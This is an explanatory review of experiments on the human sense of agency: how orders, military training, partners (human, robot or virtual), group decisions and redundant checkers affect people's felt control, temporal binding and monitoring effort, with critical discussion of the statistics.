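People usually perceive a shorter delay when they press the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes their finger move. Researchers therefore treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. Because few people are good at judging milliseconds, researchers compare each person's average over dozens of trials in each condition, and exclude anyone whose estimates do not rise with the real delay.

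### The 2016 experiments

Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, tested female students in pairs. One student, the agent, sat facing the other with a keyboard between them. One key earned the agent 5 pence and harmed her partner, and the other key did neither. The harm was a loss of 5 pence in one group and, in a smaller group, a painful electric shock that made the partner's hand twitch visibly. The students later swapped roles. Unlike Milgram's participants, they knew that the shocks were real and what they felt like.

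Each agent first chose freely which key to press for 60 trials while the experimenter looked away. For the next 60, the experimenter stood beside her, watched her, and told her each time which one to press. The researchers call this coercion, although they did not threaten anyone, which would have been unethical.

The average estimate was 370 ms when agents chose freely and 437 ms when they followed orders. The true average was 500 ms, so binding, the amount by which agents underestimated the interval, fell by about half, from 130 ms to 63 ms. Estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those in a control condition in which the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down. Caspar and colleagues concluded that people following orders may experience their actions as closer to passive movements than to fully voluntary ones.

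A second experiment, with 20 women and electric shocks, gave a similar result: 366 ms under free choice and 424.5 ms under orders. This time, participants also rated how responsible they had felt. The average was 87% for free choice, 35% for following orders and 18% when the experimenter moved their finger. Participants therefore felt clearly more responsible when obeying than when being moved, although their time estimates did not clearly differ between the two.

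The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Such recordings show a brief negative voltage, the auditory N1, about a tenth of a second after a sound. The N1 was about a quarter smaller when agents followed orders, although the tones were identical. Caspar and colleagues took this to mean that the brain processes the results of an action less when somebody else has ordered it.

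The N1 is difficult to interpret, however. It was even smaller under orders than when the experimenter moved the agent's finger, so obeying was not simply like passive movement. The experimenter standing over the agents may have drawn some of their attention away from the tone. The brain can also respond more weakly to sounds that people produce themselves, which would reverse the interpretation. Caspar and colleagues replied that their tones came too long after the key press for that kind of weakening.

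#### Harmful and harmless orders

The effects on timing and on the N1 did not depend on whether the agent harmed her partner. An order to spare the partner lengthened the perceived delay about as much as an order to shock her.

This is surprising if people displace responsibility to avoid blaming themselves, as Bandura thought, because someone told not to cause harm has nothing to feel guilty about. It suggests that the timing effect comes from receiving instructions in general. The ratings can't be used to tell whether the same is true of felt responsibility, because participants gave a single rating for each condition, covering both harmful and harmless trials.

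The orders also did not make the agents much crueller. In the first experiment, agents who could give shocks chose to do so in about 31 of 60 free trials, and the experimenter then ordered them to give 30. Some agents gave at least as many shocks by choice as under orders, so their lower sense of agency cannot have been what allowed them to do harm.

The first experiment always put free choice before orders, because agents might otherwise have copied the orders in their "free" choices. Any drift in people's estimates over the session, perhaps from boredom or practice, could therefore have looked like an effect of orders. Later studies changed the sequence of conditions to deal with this problem.

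### People who give the orders

If a person feels less responsible when following an order, the person who gives it might feel more responsible. *Only giving orders?* (2018) tested this with groups of three women, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander decided whether the agent should shock the victim, and both commander and agent earned money if the agent did. In a comparison condition, the agent chose for herself while the commander watched. Half the groups started with each condition.

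Agents again perceived a longer delay under orders (487 ms) than when they chose freely (437 ms). Commanders estimated 477 ms when they gave the orders and 475 ms when they only watched. On this measure, orders reduced the agents' sense of agency without increasing the commanders'.

Agents rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they obeyed, while commanders rated theirs at 81.5% when they gave the orders. The ratings of an obedient agent and her commander add up to more than the rating of one free agent, so on this measure responsibility moved to the commander without disappearing.

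The researchers suggested that the commanders may have reported a high sense of responsibility because they knew they ought to feel it. But people can feel fully responsible for something they did not physically do. A manager who orders a dismissal, for example, can feel responsible for it without feeling that she typed the letter. The commanders' low binding could simply reflect that they had not pressed the key themselves.

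In a second experiment, commanders therefore pressed a key that displayed the order on the agent's screen. Their time estimates still did not depend on whether the agent had to obey. But the interval they judged included the time the agent took to respond, so it was longer and more variable than in the other experiments. The researchers thought this was unlikely to explain the result, since other studies have found binding over delays of up to four seconds.

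The commanders rated their responsibility at 90% when the agent had to obey them and 42% when the agent could ignore them. Because their ratings fell when they had less control over the outcome, it is less likely that they were merely giving the answer expected of someone in charge.

In the first experiment, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as agents, but in the second they chose fewer, so giving orders did not consistently make people harsher. The researchers suggested that agents in the second experiment were harsher because the victim couldn't tell who had made the decision. They had not predicted this reversal, so it needs a separate test.

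### Cadets, privates and officers

Soldiers take orders as part of their job, so Caspar and her collaborators also tested military volunteers. The first study in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 new officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 civilian students. All were men. An army captain in uniform gave the orders to half the participants, and a scientist in civilian clothes gave them to the other half.

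The civilians showed the usual timing effect, but the cadets did not. Whether the captain or the scientist gave the orders made no detectable difference, although each combination of participant group and experimenter had only about 19 people. If people displace responsibility onto someone because of that person's authority, the captain should have had more effect than the scientist, at least on the cadets.

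A second study compared new cadets with privates and with senior cadets who had about five years of officer training. The table shows whether orders lengthened the perceived delay and weakened the N1 in each group.

| Group | Longer perceived delay under orders | Weaker N1 under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | Yes | Yes |
| New cadets, both studies | No | Yes |
| Senior cadets | Yes | No |
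| Privates | No | No |

Timing and the N1 gave opposite results for new cadets and for senior cadets. If both measured the same loss of agency, they should usually rise and fall together. Caspar and colleagues accept that the two measures are separate and that researchers still need to work out how each relates to agency.

The researchers suggested that military life weakens soldiers' sense of agency even when they choose freely, and that officer training restores it. The evidence for this is weak. They tested the new cadets at the start of their training, when the cadets had spent little time in the military. The cadets were also about three years younger than the civilians, and the privates had much less education than the senior cadets. The study did not follow the same people through their careers, so the researchers called their conclusions about training tentative.

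The scoring also removes any overall difference between groups. The researchers subtracted each participant's average from that participant's estimates, then divided by the standard deviation. This makes it easier to compare people who use the scale differently, but a cadet who added 100 ms to every estimate would receive the same scores. The scores can therefore show that orders made less difference to new cadets, but not that new cadets have a weaker sense of agency overall.

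The senior cadets' results might also be explained by selection, if people with a strong sense of agency are more likely to stay in officer training. To check this, the researchers compared cadets who later left the academy with those who stayed. Those who stayed had shown a weaker sense of agency, the opposite of what one would expect from such selection. This makes selection a less likely explanation, but it does not establish that training caused the results.

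### Replications and the size of the timing effect

*Obedience induces agentic shifts* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) reports an independent replication that a Utrecht University team ran online during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants either took small amounts of money from another person or left the money alone. The other person was not a real participant, and nobody swapped roles, so participants could not be retaliating. A recorded voice gave the orders, and the experimenter left the online meeting before the task began.

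The researchers analysed the results of 42 of the 45 people who completed the experiment. The average estimate was 348 ms under free choice and 370 ms under orders. The gap was about the same whichever condition came first, which is evidence that the original effect was not just drift over the session. But the gap was 21 ms, less than a third of the 67 ms in the first experiment of 2016.

The order of the conditions did affect behaviour. Participants took the money in 36% of free trials if they had started with free choice, but in only 14% if they had started with orders. They also rated their autonomy during free choice lower if they had followed orders first. Following orders first therefore seems to have affected later choices, although it had no detectable effect on the timing measure.

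Akyüz and colleagues did not ask whether participants believed they were taking money from a real person. This is a serious gap in a study about harm, since anyone who did not believe this would have had no reason to feel guilty. It matters less for the timing effect, which did not depend on harm in the earlier experiments either.

#### Variation between people

The p-value of 0.002 may also make the result look more certain than it is. Akyüz and colleagues analysed about 5,000 individual estimates with a statistical model that allowed average estimates to differ from person to person, but it does not appear to have allowed the effect of orders to do so. The article describes participants as the only random factor, and the test has almost as many degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information) as there are trials.

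If orders affect some people much more than others, 120 estimates from one person are not 120 independent pieces of evidence about people in general. If the individual effects had a standard deviation of 45 ms, similar to the spread in the scanner study described below, the standard error for 42 people would be about 7 ms, and a gap of 21 ms would still be statistically significant. With twice that standard deviation, the standard error would be about 14 ms, and the gap would not be significant. The gap may well remain significant in a more cautious analysis, and the researchers have published the data needed to check.

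#### The scanner study

The 2021 scanner study by Caspar and colleagues gives more reason for doubt. It tested 25 agents inside a brain scanner and 25 outside it. Inside the scanner, the perceived delay was on average 1.4 ms shorter under orders than under free choice. The 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the published spread, runs from about 22 ms shorter to 19 ms longer. This rules out an average effect in the scanner as large as those found in 2016.

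Outside the scanner, the gap was 15.8 ms. The researchers reported this as significant (p = 0.036), but they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.07. In both settings, responsibility ratings fell by over 60% under orders.

Caspar and colleagues suggested that orders had less effect on perceived time in the scanner because the experimenter was in another room. Milgram's participants were also much more likely to disobey when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone. But the experimenter's absence would not explain why the ratings fell just as steeply in the scanner as outside it. The timing effects inside and outside the scanner also did not differ significantly, so there may be no difference to explain. The agents outside the scanner, unlike those inside, had all just been victims.

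The table compares the experiments that give estimates in milliseconds. The figures for the 2021 study are calculated from its binding scores.

| Experiment | People analysed | Free choice | Under orders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, first experiment | 58 | 370 | 437 | 67 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, second experiment | 20 | 366 | 424.5 | 58.5 |
| *Only giving orders?*, first experiment, agents | 35 | 437 | 487 | 50 |
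| *Only giving orders?*, second experiment, agents | 31 | 372 | 413 | 41 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, outside the scanner | 25 | 308 | 324 | 16 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, inside the scanner | 25 | 427 | 426 | −1 |
| Akyüz and colleagues, 2024, online | 42 | 348 | 370 | 21 |

The effect is in the expected direction everywhere except in the scanner, but it is much smaller in the later studies. It might have shrunk because of recorded orders, less contact with the experimenter or the unusual settings, or because the first small studies overestimated it. Apart from the Utrecht experiment, all these studies come from Caspar and her collaborators, so a large preregistered test by another laboratory would be particularly useful.

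#### What the scanner showed

The scanner study was mainly intended to find out why orders affect some people's sense of agency more than others'. Under orders, participants whose binding held up tended to have more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, an area near the midline at the front of the brain. The same was true of those whose responsibility ratings held up. The researchers suggested that the area helps people maintain a sense of control when someone else tells them what to do.

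This interpretation goes beyond the evidence. The study found a correlation among 25 people, and the researchers did not alter anyone's brain activity. The area also contributes to other processes, such as resolving a conflict between two possible actions. Someone who dislikes an order may experience such a conflict and also feel responsible for obeying, even if the conflict does not cause the feeling.

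### What the perceived delay measures

A reliable change in perceived time does not necessarily mean that the sense of agency has changed. *Intentional binding without intentional action*, a NeuroBanter blog post by one of the researchers involved, describes a 2019 virtual-reality experiment led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom. Participants wore a headset that showed a virtual hand and a button. In one condition, they pressed the button by moving their own hand. In another, their real hand stayed still while they saw the virtual hand press the button and felt a touch on their finger. In a third, the button went down by itself.

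Binding was about the same whether or not participants had moved, and in both cases it differed from binding when the button moved by itself. In a follow-up, however, participants reported a stronger sense of agency when they had pressed the button themselves, so binding did not match their reported agency. The researchers argued that people perceive any two events as closer together in time if they believe one caused the other, whether or not anyone intended them.

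Other researchers still consider voluntary action necessary for binding. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* cites substantial evidence for that view but describes the relation between binding and agency as unresolved. Some experiments also find no binding. In the virtual-reality study *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, participants perceived longer delays after active movements than after passive ones when the real delay was 400 or 600 ms. The researchers concluded that participants lacked an implicit sense of agency, but it is equally possible that the measure failed.

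Some studies have found a positive correlation between binding and responsibility ratings, and others have found none. Among people tested in a scanner, those whose ratings fell more under orders also tended to show a larger drop in binding (r = 0.38). Even if this correlation is accurate, one measure accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other.

Caspar and colleagues agreed in their reply that people can show binding without acting, and said this makes it essential to compare conditions that differ in only one respect. In both conditions of their scanner study, participants heard a spoken instruction, pressed a key and caused a predictable result. The conditions differed only in whether the participant or the experimenter had chosen the key, so a general tendency to link causes with effects could not explain a difference between them.

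This answers the objection from virtual reality well, at least for experiments that match the conditions so closely. It works less well for the first experiment of 2016, where the experimenter looked away during free choice but stood over the agent and spoke to her when giving orders. The answer also shows only that any difference in binding is related to who makes the choice, not that binding measures felt responsibility.

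### Orders or a lack of choice

The effect of orders may be a result of having fewer options. People can lack a choice without being given an order, as when a reviewer's software offers only an "approve" button. Caspar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, which involved no harm or authority figure, in which binding was stronger when people selected an action themselves than when they received an instruction.

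The military study partly addresses this objection. All the groups could press either of two keys under free choice and only one under orders, yet only some showed the timing effect. Caspar and colleagues concluded that the context of a choice must matter as well as the number of options. But choosing for oneself may affect time perception more in some groups than in others, without coercion playing any part.

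The second experiment in *Only giving orders?* comes closer to separating the two. In one condition, the computer displayed an order at random, regardless of which key the commander had pressed. Everyone knew this, so the agent had to follow the order with no reason to think the commander wanted it.

Random orders had about the same effect as genuine ones. Agents estimated 411 ms after a random order and 413 ms after a genuine one, and rated their responsibility at 36% and 37%. If agents displace responsibility onto the person who decided what they should do, a random order should have had less effect, so the result suggests that losing the choice matters more than having someone else make it. But the agents may still have seen the experimenter as the real authority, since the experimenter had told them to obey whatever appeared on the screen. A cleaner test would also have to remove that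 authority, for example by disabling one of the keys. Other researchers have tried the reverse, adding a second person who could act but gave no orders.

The low ratings may therefore describe the situation accurately. An agent who gives a shock because she has to follow an instruction has less control than one who chooses to do it for 5 pence. The agent following orders can say that she was 35% responsible without making excuses or feeling unusually detached from her action. In their 2021 article, Caspar and colleagues say they are not claiming that orders lead people to strategically shift responsibility for harm onto others.

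### Whether reduced agency leads to obedience

In 2016, Caspar and colleagues suggested that a weaker link between people's actions and their results might help explain why so many people obey. Researchers can only test this if some people disobey, but in the 2021 study, agents in the scanner disobeyed an average of only 1.4 of 48 orders. Disobedience was also extremely rare in the military study, so the researchers could not examine whether a strong sense of agency helps people resist.

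Even a clear difference in sense of agency between obedient and disobedient people would not show that feeling less agency makes people obey. The experiments measure agency after people have received an order and pressed a key, so obeying may have reduced their sense of agency. To test whether reduced agency leads to obedience, researchers would have to change people's sense of agency before giving them an order, then see whether they obey.

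Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, got more people to disobey by telling them explicitly that they did not have to follow the instructions. In pilot studies without this reminder, nobody disobeyed. The preregistered study compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians from an earlier experiment. All the cadets refused at least one order to give a shock, and over 60% refused at least a tenth of the orders.

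Cadets who refused more often tended to perceive shorter delays, which would suggest a stronger sense of agency. The correlation was −0.43 for scores adjusted to each person's average and −0.29 for the unadjusted errors, though the evidence for the latter was inconclusive. They also tended to say they felt more responsible (r was about 0.3). These results are compatible with the idea that a sense of agency helps people resist orders, but refusing may also have made the cadets feel more in control.

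Across individual trials, however, cadets tended to perceive longer delays when they disobeyed than when they obeyed, as if they felt less agency over the decision to refuse. The statistical evidence for this was also weak. *When the brain says “No!”* (Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar, 2024), the earlier experiment with civilians, found no reliable difference in adjusted estimates between obeying and disobeying.

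Every trial in the 2025 study began with an order, so the study cannot replicate the difference between orders and free choice. Permission to refuse also makes obeying a choice, so a cadet who gives a shock after hearing that he need not do so may feel much more responsible than someone who believes that he has to obey.

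## Sense of control when another person or a machine could act

Unlike an order, a colleague who could do the same job doesn't take away any of a person's options. If people feel less in control beside such a colleague than they do alone, a lack of options can't be the reason.

### A marble that either player could stop

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, tested this with a game. A marble rolled down a slope, and participants had to press a button to stop it before it crashed off the end. They lost points for stopping it, but lost more if it crashed. Participants played some rounds alone. In others, they believed that a partner in the next room could also stop the marble, although a computer controlled the partner's moves. The game resembles a volunteer's dilemma, because each player would rather the other pressed the button.

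In rounds where participants stopped the marble themselves, they rated their control over the outcome lower if the partner could have acted, even though the partner had done nothing. The feedback-related negativity, a brain response measured as a change in voltage at the scalp 200 to 300 ms after a person sees the result of an action, was also smaller when the partner could have acted. The researchers took this as a sign that people monitor the results of their actions less closely when somebody else could have acted.

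*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review, says that other people reduce agency by making it less clear who caused an outcome. This can happen, for example, when two people enter a room, flick different switches at the same moment and wonder which of them turned on the light (*Social Agency as a continuum*). But this uncertainty can't explain the marble result, because participants saw immediately who had stopped the marble.

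Beyer and colleagues had participants rate their control and described the finding as diffusion of responsibility. But a person can feel less in control of a result and still feel fully responsible for it.

### Excuses and the effort of predicting a partner

People often play down their part in a bad result to protect their self-image. If that fully explained the lower ratings, having a partner should lower them most after a heavy loss, when people have the most to excuse.

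In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018) used a similar game to study this and brain activity before people act. Participants had to stop a balloon before it burst. They lost between 1 and 30 points if they stopped it, usually fewer if they waited longer, and 80 to 99 if it burst. They lost nothing if their partner stopped it. The researchers analysed brain scans from 20 people, and another 19 played outside the scanner.

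Participants felt less in control when they lost more points and when a partner could have acted. But a partner reduced their sense of control by about the same amount however much they lost, as in the marble experiment. The brain response to the marble results came within about a quarter of a second, which leaves little time to think of an excuse.

This is good evidence against a purely self-serving explanation, but it doesn't rule out every kind of excuse. Participants always lost something when they stopped the balloon, so they may have shared the blame for small losses as well as large ones. A study this small could also have missed a modest tendency to blame the partner more for large losses.

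The researchers attribute the reduced sense of control to the effort of predicting a partner's actions. Before pressing the button, a participant has to consider whether the partner is about to press it, which makes it harder to decide when to act. Earlier experiments had found that people feel less in control of a result when something disrupts their choice of action or when they have to keep other information in mind.

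The brain scans only partly support the idea that thinking about the partner lowers the sense of control. Several areas associated with thinking about other people's minds were more active when a partner could act. One of them, the precuneus, was also more active in rounds where participants felt less in control. Activity in another, the temporo-parietal junction, had no detectable relation to the ratings of control. The evidence for this idea is therefore a correlation in one brain area among 20 people.

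If this explanation is correct, a difficult decision should reduce the sense of control even when nobody else is involved, and sharing a task should have little effect when the partner's next move is obvious.

### Deciding alone, in a pair or by vote

People may also feel less responsible in a group because their choice has less influence on the outcome. In the marble game, whoever pressed the button decided the outcome. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022) studied joint decisions. The study tested 46 people and analysed the results of 40.

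In each of 384 rounds, participants chose between two gambles, believing that one had a better chance of winning. In fact, every gamble won half the time. Participants sometimes chose alone. In a pair, each player chose a gamble but only one player's choice counted. In a group of five, the majority decided. In other rounds, another player chose for the participant, who only pressed a button agreed in advance. In two thirds of the rounds, participants rated how responsible they felt for the outcome.

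Ratings were 0.76 standard deviations lower in a pair than alone, another 0.24 lower in a group of five, and another 0.96 lower when somebody else chose. These are standard deviations of each person's own ratings.

The table compares these ratings with two simple predictions. The first divides responsibility equally among the people deciding. The second uses the chance that the participant's vote decides the outcome. In a group of five, this happens when the other four votes split two against two, which has a 6 in 16 chance if they vote at random. The ratings are rescaled so that deciding alone is 100% and having no choice is 0%.

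| Who decided | Equal share | Chance of being pivotal | Rated responsibility, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A pair | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| A group of five | 20% | 38% | 49% |
| Another player | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ratings are closer to the chance of being pivotal than to an equal share, so participants who felt less responsible in a group may have been describing their influence fairly accurately. But with only two group sizes, other explanations could fit just as well.

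Excuse-making again seems to explain little of the drop in felt responsibility. Participants felt more responsible for wins than for losses, but the gap was about the same whether they decided alone, in a pair or in a group. Sharing the decision therefore reduced responsibility about equally for both, whereas excuse-making should have reduced it mainly for losses.

Participants claimed some undeserved credit. They gave half of their ratings before they knew the outcome, and these ratings serve as a baseline. When the pair or group had followed their choice and won, their ratings rose further above this baseline than when they won alone. After losses, they did not lower their ratings more in a pair or group than alone. A loss only meant missing a small bonus, so they had little reason to avoid blame.

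El Zein and colleagues also recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. The brain's response to the outcome was weaker when participants had less say in the decision. This difference appeared at about the same time after the outcome as in the marble experiment. The finding fits the earlier result but doesn't directly replicate it, because the task was different. The statistical test looked for a trend across all four conditions, including the one where participants had no choice, so it doesn't establish that sharing a decision is enough to weaken the response.

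### A robot and a faulty pump

A machine can take over a task without having any intentions for a person to predict. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had 30 people play the balloon game with Cozmo, a small robot that could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. In the solo rounds, the robot moved away and went into sleep mode. In the joint rounds, it was set to step in 60% of the time, but only if the balloon was close to bursting and the participant had not yet acted.

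Participants who stopped the balloon themselves again reported less control when the robot could have stopped it. In a further experiment, with 26 people analysed, the drop was about the same with the robot as with a human partner.

Participants may really have had less control when the robot could act, because stopping the balloon themselves saved fewer points. They lost about 90 points on average when the balloon burst and usually about 10 when they stopped it, so stopping it saved about 80 points when they were alone. But if the robot would have stepped in 60% of the time, they would have lost an average of only 36 points by doing nothing, so stopping the balloon saved about 26. Participants did not know the exact chance, but they could see that less depended on them.

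To separate this from the effect of having a partner, Ciardo and colleagues had another 30 people play with a faulty air pump instead of the robot. The pump sometimes broke down before the balloon burst, which spared players any loss, just as the robot did. The average rating was 0.1 points lower than with a working pump, which was not a significant difference. The researchers concluded that people feel less in control only if they see the other party as an agent with intentions.

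The comparison is too uncertain to establish this. The confidence interval for the pump, calculated from the published statistics, includes a drop about as large as the one with the robot, and the two drops do not differ significantly. Participants' perceptions of the robot, measured by questionnaire, also had no detectable relation to how much control they felt beside it.

### A partner on the screen

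Beyer was one of the researchers in the robot study, so it was not an independent replication. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) is one, by a separate team at the University of East Anglia. Participants played online and had to stop a growing circle before it turned red. Their partner was "Bobby", a smiling emoji that the instructions introduced as a virtual agent. Bobby could stop the circle in 30% of rounds, and only when the circle was nearly full size.

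The table shows ratings from the robot, pump and Bobby experiments for rounds in which the participant acted. The last column gives the drop as a share of the full range of the scale.

| Experiment | People analysed | Scale | Alone | Partner or pump could stop it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciardo and colleagues, robot | 30 | 1–8 | 6.50 | 6.23 | 4% |
| Ciardo and colleagues, faulty pump | 30 | 1–8 | 5.82 | 5.72 | 1% |
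| Ciardo and colleagues, robot and human | 26 | 1–8 | 6.58 | 6.28 | 4% |
| Le and colleagues, first experiment | 123 | 1–100 | 68.7 | 63.5 | 5% |
| Le and colleagues, second experiment | 102 | 1–100 | 71.6 | 62.0 | 10% |

The drop in rated control is one of the better replicated findings in this area, but it is small. By comparison, ratings of responsibility typically fell by more than half in the experiments on orders.

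In their second experiment, Le and colleagues also told participants in some rounds that Bobby was watching but could not act. Ratings of control in those rounds averaged 69.7, not significantly different from playing alone and clearly higher than when Bobby could act. This suggests that someone else's presence alone does not reduce the sense of control. We can't tell from this result whether control felt lower when Bobby could act because participants had to predict Bobby's actions or because less depended on them, since neither applies when Bobby can't act.

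The result also makes it unlikely that a partner needs a body to reduce people's sense of control, which Ciardo and colleagues had thought possible. Participants more inclined to attribute human qualities to machines did not report less control, which is further reason to doubt that the effect depends on seeing intentions in the partner.

### Ratings and time estimates in opposite directions

Le and colleagues also measured temporal binding. When participants stopped the circle, they heard a tone, and the circle changed colour about a second later or slightly sooner. They then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the gap had lasted.

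In the first experiment, participants reproduced an average of 98% of the real interval when alone and 91% when Bobby could act. In the second, the averages were 89% and 84%. The shorter reproductions indicate stronger binding with a partner, which would suggest a stronger sense of agency, although the ratings had fallen.

The evidence for stronger binding is much weaker than the evidence for lower ratings. Le and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. The combined Bayes factor for binding in the two experiments was 3, compared with more than 1,000 for the ratings. Participants also judged the intervals poorly. In the first experiment, their average estimate rose by only 80 ms when the real interval rose by 400 ms. No other team has repeated the result.

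It is also unclear whether binding increased only because Bobby could act. When Bobby only watched, participants reproduced 87% of the interval, which did not differ significantly from either of the other conditions. The ratings support the claim that a partner has to be able to act, but the time estimates do not.

If the two results really do differ in direction, ratings and binding can't both measure the same experience. Le and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect a conscious judgement about who controls the outcome, while binding reflects a more automatic link between one's own action and its effect. A partner might strengthen that link because people need to keep track of which actions are their own.

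They also suggest that binding grows when people have more of a choice. Somebody playing alone has to act to avoid the worst result, while somebody playing with Bobby can reasonably wait. This could also explain why binding often weakened under orders, which remove a choice. Ratings would fall in both situations because the outcome depends less on the participant. Measuring binding with the faulty pump would help test this, since the pump also makes waiting reasonable but performs no actions that people could confuse with their own.

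Binding may not be specific to a person's own actions. Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, found it for the actions of an artificial agent. Given this finding and the earlier criticisms of binding as a measure, people's ratings are a better guide to how much control they feel. Researchers who measured only binding might have concluded that Bobby made people feel more in control, when people reported feeling less in control.

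How much control people report may have little to do with how they act. *Social Agency as a continuum* suggests that a reduced sense of agency may contribute to the bystander effect and social loafing. In the first experiment with Bobby, participants stopped the circle in 82% of rounds when alone and 68% when Bobby could act, partly because Bobby sometimes acted first. But how often participants acted did not predict how much control they felt.

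## Two people monitoring the same automation, and double checks at work

In the marble and balloon games, participants saw at once whether anyone had acted in time. People who monitor reliable equipment seldom get such quick feedback. Skipping a check has no visible consequence unless the machine fails just then, so someone can be careless for months before anybody notices. Organisations often respond by giving the same check to a second person. Whether this helps depends largely on how much less carefully the two people check once they know about each other.

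### Why people try less hard in groups

People pulling a rope together may pull at different moments, which wastes effort even if everyone tries their hardest. They may also try less hard, and only this counts as social loafing. To isolate it, Ingham and colleagues (1974) had blindfolded people pull a rope in front of others who only pretended to pull. With nobody else pulling, bad timing could not waste effort, yet people still pulled less hard than they did alone.

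In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies of social loafing in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of about d = 0.44. If effort follows a bell curve, the average person working alone tries harder than about 67% of people working in groups. Most of the studies used short laboratory tasks and all predate preregistration, so the true average may well be smaller.

Karau and Williams explained loafing by what people expect their effort to achieve. A reviewer at the stadium entrance will compare two photographs carefully if she thinks that care will improve her check, that her check will improve the result, and that the result matters. A reliable colleague weakens her expectation that her check will improve the result, because he will probably catch the mistake anyway. She could therefore put in less effort without feeling less responsible. Some participants in the mouse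 experiment reasoned similarly, thinking that their own choice would make no difference.

The meta-analysis, as summarised in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), also found that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual work, when the task seems unimportant, when they expect a co-worker to do well, and when their contribution duplicates someone else's. Human redundancy always involves duplication, and an organisation adds two more of these conditions if it picks two competent people and records only their joint decision.

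### How far two checkers can relax

In the stadium example, a lone reviewer caught 80% of wrong matches, and a pair did better as long as each member caught more than about 55%. More generally, if a lone checker catches a share q of the errors and each member of a pair independently catches a share r, the pair does better when (1 − r)² is less than 1 − q, which means:

r > 1 − √(1 − q)

The table shows this threshold for different lone checkers. The last column gives how far each person's performance can drop, as a share of what a lone checker catches, before the pair does worse than the lone checker.

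| A lone checker catches | Each member of a pair must catch more than | Largest affordable drop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
| 80% | 55% | 31% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

A second checker is therefore easiest to justify when the first misses many errors. If a lone checker catches half the errors, two people who each catch only 30% still catch more between them. But if a lone checker catches 99%, even slight loafing can cancel the benefit of adding a second. If the two tend to miss the same errors, each has to catch a larger share for the pair to do better than one checker alone.

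### Why more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might make the facilities less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons. The first is social shirking, which is much the same as loafing. The second is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once, as when a new guard is working with the thieves. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they think the extra guards have made them safe.

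Sagan illustrated shirking with an example in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, report that in this example crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews do progressively worse, eventually worse than a single operator. The following figures reproduce this pattern, assuming that someone working alone is 90% reliable, that each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by 15 percentage points, and that people fail independently.

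| Crew size | Reliability of each member | Reliability of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 94% |
| 3 | 60% | 94% |
| 4 | 45% | 91% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% |

The result depends heavily on how the 15% cut is calculated. If each newcomer instead cuts everyone's reliability by 15% of its current level, a crew of five is about 96% reliable, and reliability doesn't fall below 90% until the crew has eleven members. The example shows that adding people can make a crew less reliable, but finding out when this happens requires measuring real crews.

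Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons. Common-mode errors could make the system backfire, and shirking made their effect worse. Overcompensation alone did not make it backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about guards and do not measure how much real guards shirk.

### Pairs in a simulated chemical plant

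Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured loafing in a task where two people monitored the same machine. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, spent about 48 minutes operating a simulated chemical plant. They used mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and monitored an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers.

In each of 144 monitoring trials, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. Participants could check the diagnosis against the raw data by clicking on two readings. If they didn't start a check within five seconds, the chamber disappeared. The instructions described the system as quite reliable but not perfect, so checking seemed worthwhile.

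The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs. Members of a pair met each other and then sat side by side with a partition between them. They shared only the monitoring, and each remained solely responsible for ordering chemicals and changing the coolant. They were told that only their joint result would count, so both would get credit if either caught an error.

| Who monitored | Trials fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
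|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 84.6 | 59% |
| Either member of a pair | 125.0 | 87% |

Members of pairs checked about a quarter less than people working alone. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test, runs from about 2 to 53 trials. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people check less in pairs, but the drop could be very small or very large.

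#### Did the second person help?

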